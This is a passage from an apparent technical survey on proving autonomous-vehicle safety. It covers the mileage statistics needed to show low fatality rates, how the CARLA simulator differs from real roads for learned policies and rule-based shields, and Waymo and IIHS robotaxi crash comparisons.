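The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement slightly to 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an early estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles because the test takes longer when human drivers are safer.

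These figures are minimums. At the 2025 rate, a fleet with one death would need about 431 million miles to show the same thing, and a fleet with ten would need about 1.5 billion. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, including Mobileye's and Volvo's, rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above, and it hardly affects the 8.8 billion, because that figure assumes 96 deaths.

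CARLA tests cover far less distance. All 220 Bench2Drive routes together cover about 33 kilometres, so a car would have to drive the whole benchmark 13 million times to reach 272 million miles. Simulators can cover that distance quickly, and Gigaflow, the self-play simulator from the previous section, covered about a billion miles in under ten days. But those miles can't count toward the total, because the simulator's designers decide how often its traffic does something dangerous.

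Converting a collision rate in CARLA into a rate per mile on real roads requires knowing how often the hazard occurs there. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 miles, a figure invented for illustration. A car with no collisions in 100 simulated encounters might still hit someone in 3% of such encounters, or three times per million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that human drivers there would have about 0.34 crashes per million miles that injure a pedestrian. To show that the car stays below that rate for this one hazard, a researcher would need about 870 simulated encounters without a collision, and a road survey to measure how often pedestrians actually step out this way.

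### Where the simulator differs from the road

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt et al., 2019) lists three assumptions behind formal safety proofs: the system knows where the relevant objects are, and the designer knows what every road user might do and has an accurate model of how vehicles move. All three can be made true in a simulator, but they are not guaranteed on real roads. The table separates the effects of this difference on the learned network from its effects on the written rules.

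| Difference from the road | Neural part | Symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | the detector meets unfamiliar surfaces, light and weather | rules receive wrong or missing facts |
| Simplified physics | learned steering and braking no longer fit the car | safe distances are wrong |
| Scripted road users | the policy learns to expect predictable behaviour | the shield's model leaves out real moves |
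| Privileged state | the policy never learns to cope with sensor errors | rules look better than they would with a real detector |
| Scenes designed by the authors of the rules | training covers few situations | missing rules stay hidden |

According to Delavari and colleagues, many CARLA studies do not test transfer to the real world, so most of the measured evidence compares one simulated setting with another. For example, Fan and colleagues' detector, trained for accuracy, did far worse in fog than in clear weather, but the same graphics engine rendered both. The drop in performance on a real street could be larger or smaller.

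Fulton and colleagues built FOSSIL, a system that gets its facts from pixels. It finds objects in the Atari game Road Runner by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures, then applies safety rules to their positions. This approach works in a game where every coyote looks alike, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a reliable vision system. They suggest testing vision software for properties such as object permanence, meaning that things still exist when they are out of view. A car whose vision software had that property would keep track of Ben after he walked behind the van, but it would still fail to detect someone who had been behind it all along.

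Errors in the physics affect rules directly. Fulton and colleagues give this condition for when a car approaching a stop sign may still accelerate:

```
2b·d ≥ v² + (A + b)·(A·ε² + 2·ε·v)
```

Here d is the distance to the stop sign, v the speed, A the acceleration, b the braking, and ε the time until the next decision. At 10 metres per second, with A at 2 and b at 6 metres per second squared and half a second between decisions, the car may accelerate if the sign is at least 15.3 metres away. A wet road breaks the guarantee, as it does for the barrier function in the previous section. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared and accelerates at that distance, it stops about 5 metres past the sign.

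CARLA won't reveal this error if the simulated car brakes exactly as assumed in the rule. Delavari and colleagues also criticise simulations that ignore actuation errors, which are differences between what the program commands and what the vehicle does. At 11 metres per second, for example, a brake that responds 0.2 seconds late adds 2.2 metres to the stopping distance.

One remedy is to check the assumptions while the car drives. Fulton and colleagues tried a version of FOSSIL that learned the effects of its own actions, and it produced far better constraints than the ones they had supplied. But this test, too, was in a video game, and a car on an icy road would have to measure how well it can brake before it needs to stop for someone.

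The simulated traffic is also too well behaved. Delavari and colleagues write that training often relies on CARLA's law-abiding automatic drivers, so the policy never meets reckless drivers or jaywalkers. A policy trained this way may learn to pull out in front of cars because they always brake. Many systems also ignore turn signals and brake lights, which people use to predict what other drivers will do. A shield depends on its traffic model's assumptions about how road users behave. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, and tests with simulated pedestrians who keep to that limit can't reveal whether it is too low.

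Privileged state hides perception errors, since a rule that reads the simulator's list of pedestrians never misses one. It also makes navigation easier, because many learning agents follow exact points on the road ahead that CARLA supplies and don't have to detect the road's course themselves.

The choice of scenes seems the most serious problem for the symbolic part, because a team tends to test the situations it had in mind when it wrote the rules. Asodia and colleagues wrote rules about hidden pedestrians at crosswalks and tested them on the same kind of scene. That is a fair test of whether the rules work, but it can't reveal that a rule about cyclists is missing. Delavari and colleagues want studies limited to pedestrian encounters to move on to more complex situations, and warn that too many hand-written constraints can fit a system too closely to its training scenes. The safety guard's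 test was stronger in this respect because a different team had designed the Fail2Drive routes. It would be better still if outsiders designed the scenes after a team had finalized its rules.

### From the simulator to real vehicles

Delavari and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of CARLA studies stay in simulation, and several groups leave physical tests to future work. Roach, one of the stronger reinforcement learning drivers, transfers poorly to real roads because the images, the vehicle's response and the behaviour of other traffic differ from CARLA's. Policies trained with PPO may soon leave the intended path.

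Hardware also causes problems. Some prototype vehicles lack rear cameras, and some have a dead zone in the steering, where small commands do nothing. A policy that learned to stay in its lane with many tiny corrections would drift until a correction was large enough to have an effect. Some methods that estimate their own uncertainty also double the computing time, and a moving car can't pause for the computation as a simulator can.

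Among the rule-based methods described earlier, the lane-change policy of Li, Patel and Büskens came closest to a real-road test. It learned from two traffic rules and also ran on model cars. Alshiekh, Sharifi and Cano Córdoba, each working with colleagues, tested their shields in simulators or games. A test on a full-size car would be valuable because it would check the detector, the assumed braking and the traffic model together, and all three must be right for the safety argument to hold.

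Results from such a test should include the distance driven and the number of times a safety driver took over. If a car drives 100 kilometres without a takeover, the 95% upper bound on its takeover rate is still three per 100 kilometres. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had 11 crashes. According to Kalra and Paddock, that distance was too short to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers.

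### What robotaxi operators report

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles for that comparison. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
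|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The human figures come from police records, and small choices can distort the comparison. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash of its own cars, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes. It also leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

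The comparison includes only crashes in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count, although a safety guard could cause such crashes by stopping too cautiously. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk ones, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

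The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million Waymo miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% below, which is close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These rates depend on which incidents the researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They decided that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than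 human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Other companies don't have to disclose comparable mileage, so their crash rates are hard to assess.

Waymo's total is almost exactly 272 million miles, which would be enough only if nobody had died. *Data*, a news report on the company's service in Phoenix, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove away. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so the fleet would need at least 431 million miles. Waymo likewise says it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect standard for these cars, since it includes freeways and rural roads.

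This record is strong evidence that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver on the streets where it operates, but it doesn't validate any particular method tested in CARLA. Waymo reports its crashes by city, severity and type, but pools all versions of its software. So nobody can tell from those figures how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, written rules, or the remote staff who give the car extra information in unusual situations.

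Waymo approves each new version of its software against set criteria before release. It also maintains a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risk is acceptable. It can still find gaps after release. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although *Data* notes that federal records showed no incidents there related to freeway construction.

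### What simulation does better than the road

If a car met one hidden pedestrian every 10,000 miles, it would have to drive 8.7 million miles on real streets to meet 870 of them, and every failure could kill someone. In CARLA, a researcher can stage all 870 encounters with no risk to anyone.

Operators use simulation for the same reason. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. No road test could produce that result, but the result depends on how accurate the reconstructions are.

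A simulator can also repeat a scene exactly, which makes small tests more informative. Take the 3 and 9 collisions in 100 drives again. Suppose both systems faced the same 100 scenes, and the better one crashed only in scenes where the other also crashed. The results then differ in six scenes, and the same system does better in all six. If the systems were equally safe, a result this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time, compared with 13% for separate sets of drives. Readers can make this comparison when researchers publish the outcome of every scene, not just the totals.

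Besides obstacles and road signs, researchers could vary the conditions a shield makes assumptions about, one at a time. They could leave the shield's assumed braking at 6 metres per second squared while reducing the simulated car's actual braking to 5 and then 4, make the detector miss one pedestrian in 50, or have a child run at 4 metres per second. Counting the collisions would then show how wrong each assumption can be before the protection fails.

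Simulation also suits software that changes often. Fulton and colleagues point out that if safety rests on road statistics alone, even a small change to the system means collecting them again. A simulator can test the new version on all the old scenes within days. A collision there is usually more informative than a clean drive, because the policy was trained on CARLA's graphics, physics and traffic. If it still hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a real street it was not trained on.
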